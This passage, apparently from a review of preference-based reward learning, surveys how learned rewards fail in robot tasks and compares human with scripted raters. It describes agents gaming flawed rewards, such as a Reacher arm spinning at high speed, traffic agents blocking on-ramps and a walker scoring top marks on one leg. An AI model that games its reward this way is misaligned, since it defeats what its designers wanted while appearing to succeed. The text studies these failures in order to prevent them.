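The failure in Reacher came from a learned reward that rose slightly with joint speed, which should not have counted at all. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward at each step. If speeds in the recordings never exceed 5, this adds at most 0.05 per step and rarely changes a comparison. But an agent that reaches a speed of 200 collects 2 per step, which can outweigh anything it would earn at the target. The actual agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward had correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below a successful reach, but it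 ranked a folded arm that was spinning above both.

### What makes the confusion worse

In Reacher, eight of the reward network's 13 inputs, including the joint angles and speeds, are not used in the benchmark reward. When the researchers removed these distractors, the new agents did far better, and performance fell almost linearly as they added the distractors back. This helps identify the problem, but removing distractors is a limited fix because someone who knows exactly which features matter has already specified much of the reward.

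Noisy labels also made the agents behave worse, even though the researchers generated the noise with the Bradley-Terry formula, as the fitting method assumes. More surprisingly, adding more noisy comparisons worsened the agents' behaviour. One reward with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse behaviour than another that was fitted to less data and had an accuracy of 98.5 per cent.

Tien and colleagues suggest that larger datasets contain more near-identical runs, so a larger share of the labels is wrong. This effect looks too small to be the full explanation. With runs spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, the share of pairs from the same level rises only from 14.5 per cent in the smallest dataset to 16.4 per cent in the largest.

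In another experiment, the reward network's input did not include the food's position. A robot trained on the learned reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward learned to feed the patient without that information, so its absence hindered learning the reward more than learning the task. Raters often base their judgements on things that a robot's sensors do not record, so this failure is likely to matter outside simulation.

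Making the reward network larger steadily improved the agents only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. Larger networks also did worse with the smallest dataset, though in that case the validation accuracy was some indication of the problem.

Nearly every attempted fix failed on the Itch Scratching task, where a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact, and does not press too hard. The learned reward failed to capture this combination even with perfect labels, no distractors and full information. Adding an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved success. A network can therefore receive all the inputs needed to compute the right reward and still learn a simpler combination of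 them that predicts the comparisons.

### How training changes the behaviour being judged

All of these errors become serious because the new agent moves away from the behaviour on which the reward was fitted. Tien and colleagues measured this shift by training a classifier to tell the recorded steps from the new agent's steps. The resulting score estimates the KL divergence between the two sets and is 0 if they are indistinguishable. In Feeding, it was 4.7 when the reward network received information about the food and 45.7 when it did not. With noisy labels, it was 13.2. An exception was Reacher with the largest dataset, where noisy labels led to a slightly smaller shift than perfect ones.

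Checks on the recorded behaviour can therefore rank two rewards in the wrong order. In Feeding, the reward fitted to noisy labels had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the one fitted to perfect labels on the recorded steps (0.136 against 0.165), but a larger distance on the steps the agents took during training (0.164 against 0.130).

A short derivation shows what accuracy on the recordings can guarantee. Put the learned and true rewards on the same scale, and let ε be the average size of the learned reward's error over the recorded steps. Measure a policy's return as its average reward per step. If a policy takes no kind of step more than C times as often as it occurs in the recordings, the learned reward misjudges its return by at most C × ε. The policy that maximises the learned reward can then be worse than the best policy only if the learned reward overrates the first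 or underrates the second, so

regret ≤ (C_learned + C_best) × ε

where the two values of C belong to those two policies. If the recordings include every possible step, C has an upper limit, and regret goes to zero as the error does. But for any fixed error, however small, some recordings cover part of the behaviour so thinly that C is enormous and the guarantee is worthless.

The feeding robot can be reduced to three positions to show this. Suppose that the agent can stay wherever it likes.

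| Spoon position | Share of recorded steps | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| At the mouth | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Behind the head | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward has an average error of only 0.02. If a rater compares single steps drawn at random, it predicts 98 per cent of the choices between steps of different true value. But an agent that maximises the learned reward stays behind the head forever and gets a true return of 0, while the recorded behaviour averages 0.495 and the best policy gets 1. The agent takes the bad step 100 times as often as the recordings do, so the bound on regret is 2.04, which is uninformative because regret on this task cannot exceed 1.

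Poorer coverage makes the reward look more accurate. If the position behind the head made up 0.1 per cent of the recordings instead of 1 per cent, held-out accuracy would rise to 99.8 per cent, but the agent would behave in exactly the same way.

### Keeping the agent close to the recordings

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a remedy on this idea. They start with a base policy, such as the one that produced the recordings, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the steps this policy takes. They define reward hacking as training an agent on the proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy gets. By this definition, the three-position agent is reward hacking, even though its learned reward correlates with the true reward at r = 0.92.

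Write G for the agent's gain in learned return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the learned reward, and T for its gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. To calculate it, square the agent's share of time on each kind of step, divide by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1. The bound does not apply if the agent takes steps that the base policy never takes.

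For an agent that stays at the mouth, G is 0.93 and χ² is 1.02, which guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.30 per step. The actual gain is 0.505. For an agent that stays behind the head, G is 2.86 but χ² is 99, so the right-hand side is negative and guarantees no gain. The penalty makes the flaw much less harmful but does not remove it. An agent that maximises the right-hand side spends about 92 per cent of its time at the mouth and 8 per cent behind the head, and has a true return of 0.92.

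Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Their tighter bound raises the guarantee for staying at the mouth from 0.30 to 0.36. However, both bounds are positive only when G exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the tighter one does not certify any additional policies as better than the base.

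Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on three control tasks with flawed hand-written rewards. In the traffic task, the flawed reward was average speed, and agents raised it by blocking the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The figures below are median true returns over five runs.

| Task | Base policy | Flawed reward, no penalty | Flawed reward with penalty | True reward |
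|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse on all three tasks. It achieved about 85 per cent of the available improvement over the base policy in traffic control and insulin dosing, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task, where good behaviour may differ more from the base policy. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true return. The theoretical value for the penalty strength depends on r, which is unknown in practice.

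*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that coverage matters even when the statistical model is correct. In its example, four actions have rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and the first two share a feature with a true weight of −1. All but one of the comparisons are between those two actions, so they provide no information about the shared feature's weight. Only the last comparison, between the second and third actions, provides any.

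The noisy rater gets that comparison wrong with probability 0.27. The fitted reward then gives the shared feature a positive weight, and the agent may choose one of the two worst actions and lose at least 1. More comparisons of the first pair cannot correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however many there are.

Their solution is to make the agent pessimistic about the reward. It gives each action the lowest value that is plausible given the comparisons, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. The fourth action beats the third because of the same feature that separates the first from the second, and the data determine that feature's weight well. The pessimistic agent's loss therefore shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a similar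 guarantee for comparisons of whole trajectories. The guarantee applies to any policy that the data cover, and they also prove that some such coverage is necessary.

### Looking inside the learned reward

Another approach is to inspect the reward function before training an agent on it. A saliency map shows how much the function's output changes when each input changes slightly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied such maps to reward functions fitted directly to the true reward values, which is an easier problem than learning from comparisons.

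In one experiment, an agent in a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after each step, although the true reward also depends on the image before it. The researchers guessed that the learned function gave 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. They tested this with edited images. The function wrongly gave close to 1 when the goal was deleted and close to 0 when the agent was on one of two goals.

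Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in a grid that really had two goals. Agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The inspection had correctly identified a strange rule, but the rule was harmless in this environment. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same rule would be disastrous in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

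A similar problem appeared in Atari games. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display, and its output became noisy when the researchers removed the display. In Breakout, the learned reward relied mainly on the ball, and its output did not change. Yet new agents' returns fell more in Breakout (by 37 per cent, from 142 to 90) than in Seaquest (by 24 per cent, from 712 to 540). Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so removing it cannot have affected returns only through the learned reward.

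Saliency maps are misleading here because they count every change in the learned reward's output as important, even changes such as rescaling that don't affect which behaviour is best. A tiny change in output can also have a large effect on behaviour, for example when it swaps the values of the two best states.

These maps can also make a serious flaw look minor. In Reacher, the learned reward changed only slightly with joint speed, so a map alone would give little cause for concern. Tien and colleagues identified the problem by comparing the map with how much each input varied while the trained agent was acting, and joint speed varied a great deal. That comparison requires a trained agent. Before training, it is more useful to test the reward on edited inputs, provided someone thinks of the right edits. A single test with the spoon behind the head would have revealed the flaw in the feeding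 reward.

### Adding the missing comparisons

Online feedback is the most direct response to these results, since it would let a rater mark down the spoon behind the head once the robot had tried it. Tien and colleagues accept that active or repeated questioning may help, but they did not test it. With a physical robot, online feedback also requires the robot to do the wrong thing at least once.

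Choosing better questions can also help. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking for comparisons between pairs whose feature differences are least covered by the data. In their four-action example, this would mean asking again about the second and third actions, where the fit needs more data. Shin and colleagues choose questions from recordings, which is safer but rules out questions about behaviour that nobody recorded.

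Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotics researchers need to collect and share far more examples of bad behaviour. They compared three general-purpose reward models with people's scores for videos of real robots. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs correctly on picking and placing, but only 52 to 62 per cent on using tools (guessing would give 50). In a separate demonstration, a robot that had been told to avoid a bowl knocked a lid into it, and all three models still gave the robot high rewards.

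Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successes. When they showed one model videos of real failures first, its judgments matched people's more often. They took the descriptions of those failures from the evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on a task that nobody has evaluated.

However, adding more examples of bad behaviour is not enough by itself. The recordings in the three-robot study already ranged from expert to completely random behaviour, and the feeding data included spilled food. But both lacked the particular bad behaviour that the learned reward scored too highly. Random actions rarely make an arm spin at full speed, while an agent trained to maximise the wrong reward does so reliably.

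Accuracy can still be informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a method that also learns the strength of each preference. With labels derived from the benchmark rewards, the method generally raised accuracy on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker2D and a highway-merging task, and the agents improved as well. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that, for language models, accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted which reward would lead to the better model much more reliably than accuracy on a separate benchmark did. This second result suggests measuring accuracy on situations the trained agent will meet.

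### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison records which run a person prefers, but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each choice. Suppose a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red cube to one that picks up a small blue cube. Size and colour explain these choices equally well, but the reason "the cube is larger" shows that the person is choosing by size.

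Their method, ReCouPLe, turns a run into a list of numbers φ. A fixed language model turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ. The reward for the run is φ · θ, and the method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training makes the reward from the first part predict the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two runs in the reward from the remainder, so colour can affect the remainder but should not decide the comparison. The looser version lets the remainder's reward differ between the runs, as long as the reason accounts for more of the difference.

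The researchers tested this with simulated cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and always blue for placing. They then swapped the colours. The accuracies below compare the stricter version with a method that learned from the same tasks without reasons.

| Task and input | No reasons, original colours | No reasons, swapped colours | With reasons, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
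| Picking, trained on two tasks, object data | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Placing, trained on two tasks, object data | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Picking, trained on two tasks, camera images | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Pulling, trained on four tasks, object data | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

In the third row, where the colours were swapped, the reward learned from images was wrong about five times in six because it mostly followed colour. Its original accuracy was therefore very misleading. Adding reasons corrected many of these errors but made the results on pulling slightly worse.

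Reasons also helped more than extra comparisons. On the picking task with object data, accuracy after the swap was 0.73 with 200 comparisons per task that included reasons, and 0.69 with 2,000 that did not. Accuracy was still 0.78 when only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons had reasons.

Policies trained on recordings with these rewards succeeded more often than policies trained with rewards learned without reasons, and more often than plain imitation, so the reward helped. On Meta-World, the method also raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.66 on a pick-and-place task it had not been trained on. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 on Meta-World between accuracy under changed conditions and success, but they compared only four kinds of reward model.

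A program rather than a person supplied all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it gave the same correct reason every time, and in Meta-World it sampled reasons according to how much each part of the benchmark reward had contributed to the choice. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, or leave out something they take for granted.

Even an honest reason from a rater might not have helped the feeding robot. A rater who prefers one run "because the spoon is closer to the mouth" is right, but if every clip shows the spoon in front of the face, that reason fits the signed difference as well as the distance. The rater would still need to see, or at least imagine, a spoon on the wrong side of the head to distinguish the two.

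## Control experiments with human raters

In most of the experiments described so far, programs labelled the clips. Human raters make mistakes that a program does not, and they may also want something the benchmark reward leaves out. Either can lower the benchmark score, so a low score from human labels is hard to interpret. This problem was easy to overlook at first because human labels did nearly as well as labels from programs.

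### Eight robots and 700 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks: a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a cheetah, an ant, a reaching arm and two with pendulums. On each task, one agent learned from 700 comparisons by a person. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons by a scripted rater, or from the benchmark reward. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes.

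With 700 labels, the agents came close to those trained on the benchmark reward. Human labels were typically slightly less useful than scripted ones, and about half as useful on the worst task. With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the benchmark reward. The researchers suggest the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward as well as for the high reward itself.

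The evidence from human raters is limited. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five. If human labels look half as good as scripted ones on a task, the run may just have been unlucky. The raters also differed between tasks. One of the researchers labelled the clips for the arm and the cheetah because time was short, and contractors who knew nothing about the method labelled the rest.

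On the ant task, human labels clearly beat scripted ones. The researchers instructed raters in writing to judge first whether the four-legged robot was upright, and to use speed to the right only as a tiebreaker. The benchmark also has a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for training. The human labels therefore did better because the researchers had described the task better in the instructions than in the reward formula. This result is encouraging for training an ant to walk, but it is weaker evidence that the method recovers a reward function, since the raters were not applying the one used for scoring.

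The instructions for the reaching arm differ from the benchmark more subtly. They tell raters that being near the target for half a clip and far from it for the other half is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at the target and half 20 centimetres away, while another stays 10 centimetres away. A reward that falls linearly with distance gives both the same return, but a rater who follows the instructions prefers the second.

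In Enduro, a racing video game, the agent has to pass other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely passes any, so the game score gives it little to learn from. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outscored one trained on the game score with the same kind of algorithm.

### Behaviour that no benchmark rewards

Christiano and colleagues also taught simulated robots tasks for which nobody had written a reward. The hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In benchmark tasks, a robot may learn about the task from the simulator as well as from the labels. These results avoid that problem because nothing in the hopper's simulator favours a backflip, so the information must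 have come from the rater.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an interface that shows all the recent behaviour in a circular chart and lets the user compare groups of clips. Each judgement about two groups produces several labelled pairs.

| Robot | Behaviour | Labelled pairs | Labelling time |
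|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Standing up and sitting | 601 | About 35 minutes |
| Walker | The splits | 616 | 40 minutes |
| Hopper | Double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes |

In both papers, the researchers did the labelling themselves, knew which comparisons the algorithm needed, and judged success by watching the result. Kompatscher and colleagues explain that if a user only ever marks standing as better than lying on the ground, a robot that is meant to walk will learn to stand still. The user also has to mark crawling as better than lying still. Someone who has trained such agents knows to look for these pairs, but an ordinary rater might not. The demonstrations therefore show what an agent can learn from a skilled rater. They also cover only the agent trained while the labels were being collected, and neither paper reports training a second agent on the finished backflip reward.

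People can also correct a benchmark that rewards the wrong behavior. PEBBLE, a method that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, reduces the number of labels needed by letting the agent explore on its own before the first comparison and recalculating the rewards for past experience whenever the reward network changes. In its human trials, a walker trained on the benchmark reward exploited that reward, reaching top scores while walking on only one leg. When trained with labels from people, the walker learned to use both legs.

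The benchmark formula shows why it could not have caught this. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out the DeepMind Control Suite's reward for walking, which amounts to

stand = (3h + u) / 4

reward = stand × (5m + 1) / 6

Here h depends on the height of the torso and reaches its maximum of 1 at 1.2 metres. The term u rises from 0 when the torso is upside down to 1 when it is upright, and m is forward speed in metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1. None of the terms depends on how the walker uses its legs, so a walker on one leg can earn the maximum score, and people cannot raise that score by teaching it to use both.

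### Fifty raters for every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) call earlier human trials, including PEBBLE's, cursory. Such trials usually test only the newly proposed method, do not check whether results from scripted labellers hold for people, and reveal little about the labels. The paper's own experiment directly compares human and scripted labels on the Control Suite walker's standing, walking and running tasks.

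For each task, the researchers trained agents on human labels, on scripted labels and on the benchmark reward, for 500,000 steps each. Labels arrived in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000. In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs whose majority answer was "cannot tell", then drew 100 of the rest at random to fit the reward. They repeated the draw and the training ten times. The 2,033 participants, from 46 countries, made an average of 138 judgements each, or about 280,000 in total.

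A majority vote among 50 people is far more reliable than one contractor's judgement. If each person independently picks the better of two clips 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The design therefore removes most errors caused by individual carelessness, but not errors the raters share.

The scripted rater always chose the clip with the higher benchmark return. The scores below are returns, normalised so that 1 is the return of an agent trained directly on the benchmark reward for the same number of steps.

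| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first round is the cleanest comparison. No agent had yet received any information about its task, so all of them had behaved identically, and the crowd and the program labelled the same clips. Human labels led to better agents on all three tasks. (The 1.01 for running does not mean that the robot ran well. The agent trained on the benchmark reward had barely begun to learn at that stage, so it was easy to match.)

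Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd did better because it could call a tie. The early clips show a robot flailing, and the crowd often judged them equally good, while the scripted rater always picked a winner, however small the difference in return. A tie label trains the reward network to score the two clips about equally, whereas a forced choice trains it to score one much higher. If this is right, a scripted rater that declares ties when returns are close, such as the one in B-Pref, should close much of the gap, but Metcalf and colleagues did not test one.

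The advantage of human labels did not last. Averaged over the whole labelling period, human and scripted labels performed almost equally well, and after the last round the scripted labels were ahead on every task. The gap was largest on standing, the easiest of the three tasks to learn from the benchmark reward. On that task, the agent trained on scripted labels almost matched the agent trained on the benchmark reward, while the one trained on human labels hardly improved.

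The gap appeared after labelling stopped. For the remaining 310,000 steps, both agents trained on fixed rewards, so nobody could correct an error once an agent began to exploit it. The reward learned from scripted labels held up better, at least by the benchmark's standard. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide the agent as its behaviour approaches the target, so the reward learned from their labels generalises poorly to good behaviour. But from the second round on, each agent produced its own clips, so the later scores reflect differences in what the raters saw as well as in how they judged it.

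### Did labelling get harder?

If people had found the later clips harder to judge, one would expect them to disagree more. They disagreed less. Metcalf and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If there were two equally popular answers, two raters would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and this rise would mean that their agreement went from 55 to about 73 per cent. The raters had four answers to choose from, so the real percentages will differ, but the increase is large.

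One of the paper's main findings is that labelling becomes challenging as the agent improves, but its discussion of agreement suggests that choosing becomes easier because later pairs more often contain one clearly better clip. These claims are in tension, though both could be true of different pairs. Ties became more common again after 110,000 steps on walking and running, which fits the idea that some good clips were hard to tell apart, but they kept declining on standing.

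A simpler reading is that raters can agree with one another without agreeing with the benchmark. By the eighth round, agreement among the raters was high on most of the standing clips. But over the course of training, the crowd's labels matched the scripted ones less on standing than on any other task, and standing also had the largest shortfall at the end. Confused raters would have split their votes, whereas these raters mostly agreed, often on something other than what the benchmark measures.

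In the first round, the crowd and the program gave the same label to 71 per cent of the standing pairs, 75 per cent of the walking pairs and 58 per cent of the running pairs. These figures overstate the disagreement, because the program never called a tie, so every tie the crowd called counted as a mismatch. The matching rate was also a poor guide to how the resulting agent would perform. Running had the lowest rate, yet the agents trained on the crowd's labels and the program's labels had the most similar scores on that task.

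Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether more unanimous labels produce better rewards. They ranked the first-round pairs by how much the raters agreed, then fitted rewards to the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least and 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used to fit the reward | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 most unanimous | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 drawn at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
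| The 100 least unanimous | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The least unanimous labels gave the worst results on every task, but the most unanimous labels still did much worse than randomly chosen ones on walking and somewhat worse on standing. This may be because people agree most about obvious pairs, and a reward fitted only to those learns little about the rest.

The contrast between the groups was weak, however. Removing the unusable pairs left only 173, so 27 of them belonged to both the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement groups. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the "highest agreement" labels were contentious too. The experiment is a reason not to discard pairs on which people disagree, but it does not show that disagreement is harmless.

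### When raters want something else

Metcalf and colleagues found that the agent trained on human labels for walking was running, since one frame shows both feet off the ground. They could not tell whether the agent trained to run ever had both feet off the ground at once. If it did not, the two behaviours were technically swapped.

The agent's score of 0.80 cannot show whether the learned reward captured walking in the everyday sense, because neither the raters' instructions nor the benchmark reward distinguished walking from running. The instructions, which came from Christiano and colleagues, put moving to the right first and height second, so a rater who follows them should prefer a run to a slow walk. The benchmark's speed term stops rising at 1 metre per second and never falls, so it does not penalise running.

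The standing score has the same weakness. Under the benchmark formula, a walker whose torso is perfectly upright but only 0.9 metres high, perhaps because its knees are bent, earns about 0.67 per step, compared with 1 at a height of 1.2 metres. Many people would say that the walker is standing in both cases. If the crowd thought so too, its labels would give the agent no reason to straighten its legs, and the agent would lose a third of the benchmark reward. This is only one possible explanation for the score of 0.61, since Metcalf and colleagues do not break the score down into height and posture.

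The lower scores have at least three possible sources: raters who could not see small differences, raters who saw them but did not care, and a reward network that generalised badly from good labels. Metcalf and colleagues scored the agents only by the benchmark, which cannot separate these. A direct test would be to show new raters the final behaviour of both agents, without saying which was which, and ask which one stands better. If they preferred the agent trained on scripted labels, the human labels had not captured what people want. If they preferred the agent trained on human labels, or saw no difference, the benchmark would be a poor guide to what people want.

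Cao and colleagues give some evidence that raters sometimes knowingly disagree with a benchmark's reward. Their method uses comparisons to learn a correction to a rough hand-written reward. In one test, five volunteers made 400 comparisons between clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with each clip's benchmark return shown above the animation. Cao and colleagues say that most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons like the one they illustrate, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

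This is suggestive because the volunteers could see the return and overrode it, so they hadn't just failed to notice which clip scored higher. But the paper includes only one example and no count of how often this happened. Showing the return also makes the rest of the study harder to use. The researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties and offered the return as a guide for ambiguous pairs, so the volunteers probably based some of their labels on the benchmark's score.

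With these labels, the method opened the window more reliably than PEBBLE did and learned faster. The result shows that the combination works with imperfect human labels, but it shows less clearly what the labels contributed, because the hand-written part already rewarded the arm for moving its hand towards the object. On two other tasks, Cao and colleagues trained agents on hand-written or otherwise prepared rewards alone, and success never exceeded 60 per cent. They report no such run for the window.

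### Human labels for recorded behaviour

When the agent learns only from recordings, human and scripted raters can label the same clips throughout, which avoids the diverging loops in the walker study. Luu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2026, using a method that extends a few labels to thousands of other pairs by video similarity. They took human labels for the hopper and walker from an earlier study and collected labels for the Meta-World arm from four people outside robotics.

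Luu and colleagues also ran the wrong-reward controls needed for such recordings. The fourth column below gives the better of two results, one with zero rewards and one with random rewards. The hopper and walker figures are D4RL scores, and the arm figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels | Uninformative reward | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 67.8 | 104.5 |
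| Walker, many policies | 66.3 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 | 109.9 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 83.2 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 | 56.0 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 60.5 | 81.6 |

Scripted labels averaged 78.6 and human labels 75.5, but the gap is wider when measured against the uninformative rewards. By that measure, scripted labels supplied about 86 per cent of the available gain and human labels about 71 per cent. The whole difference comes from the two walker datasets, and on the other five, human labels did as well on average as scripted ones.

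Luu and colleagues describe the drop on the walker as slight, but that understates the drop on the dataset of medium and expert skill. With human labels, the agent scored 90.8 on the benchmark there, below the 100.7 it could have scored with every reward set to zero. Perhaps the raters preferred a different gait, or a few unlucky labels spread to thousands of pairs.

Human labels worked better than scripted ones, however, on a set of hopper recordings from many policies. Scripted labels failed there with every method the researchers tried, even in large numbers, so the main experiments used human labels for this dataset. The agent then scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for the benchmark reward and 48.2 for the better uninformative reward. Anyone who had tested only scripted labels would have concluded that comparisons do not work on this dataset.

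They also tried a real robot arm, where success is easy to see without a benchmark reward. A person labelled five pairs of clips of the arm lifting a banana and ten pairs of it opening a drawer. Agents trained on the extended labels lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. Agents trained on only the original labels succeeded five times on each task, and plain imitation succeeded twice with the banana and four times with the drawer. The extended labels did better than the original ones on both tasks, but only by two or three attempts out of ten.

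Uni-RLHF, a platform and benchmark published in 2024, provides crowd labels on a larger scale, covering more than 30 tasks. It reports that agents trained on these labels were competitive with agents trained on hand-written rewards. Some of the tasks use D4RL recordings, so these results need the same controls.

### Errors that may not be errors

Kompatscher and colleagues tested their group interface on ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning. Each person spent 21 minutes training a hopper with the group interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, and the researchers varied which came first. The group interface produced 86.7 per cent more labelled pairs. Its labels contradicted the benchmark 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent for ordinary pairs.

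The paper calls these contradictions mistakes, and some of them surely were. But the experts had the same instructions as Christiano and colleagues' contractors, which gave priority to progress to the right. The hopper's benchmark can score a slower hopper in good posture above a faster one that is toppling over, so the study records an error when an expert follows the instructions and chooses the faster one.

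The experts' agents had an average benchmark return of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. The group interface produced the better agent in seven of the ten sessions, but with only ten people, the difference in returns was not statistically significant. The experts also found the group interface more tiring. It produced more labels, but these were not all separate judgements, because one decision about two groups of eight clips counts as at least eight labels. A careless decision therefore produces several wrong labels.

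Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, cite the walker study as a reason to test such methods on real people. Before anyone labels a clip, their method trains the reward network to give random behaviour the lowest reward. They report that it worked with both 16 people and scripted raters. It should help most at the stage when raters in the walker study called so many ties, because people no longer have to compare clips of flailing.

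### Raters whose standards change

Everything so far assumes that the raters have one fixed reward function in mind, even if it differs from the benchmark's. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) questions this using ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn three visual tasks: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. They rated the agent continuously as it acted, on a scale from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes per task, instead of comparing clips.

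Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to group similar moments of behaviour and found that the same person often gave them very different ratings, especially in the two longer tasks. They suggest that people's standards rise as the agent learns, so a rater who is pleased to see any exploration early on later marks it down because the agent should be heading for the treasure. Some of the inconsistency could come from the grouping, since moments the network groups together may differ in ways that matter to a person. Their explanation is still plausible, because teachers also tend to expect more of beginners as they improve.

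If standards drift like this, no single reward function can reproduce all the ratings, and averaging over time gives a reward that never matched the person's standard. Pref-GUIDE therefore compares ratings only within windows of ten consecutive moments, about five seconds, during which the person's standard has probably stayed the same. Each window yields 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the rating range.

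A second version labels each pair by a vote among the reward functions learned from different people. Ji and Chen report that agents trained on these labels did better than agents trained on detailed rewards written by experts. But while people were watching, the agents also received a reward from the environment for completing the task, so the experiment shows that human ratings can speed up learning when the agent already has a signal for the goal.

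Comparing ratings only within a short window removes the drift, but also discards the information in it. Suppose a rater gives exploration 0.5 at the start and direct movement towards the treasure 0.5 at the end. No window contains both, so the comparisons do not include the rater's preference for direct movement. The walker study's clips came from rounds 20,000 steps apart, and its raters judged two clips side by side, so they did not need to keep a constant scale. They could still change what they looked for. They might look for any sign of balance when both robots were flailing, but judge the gait, which the benchmark does not measure, when both walked well.

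## Tasks on which earlier preference-based methods fail

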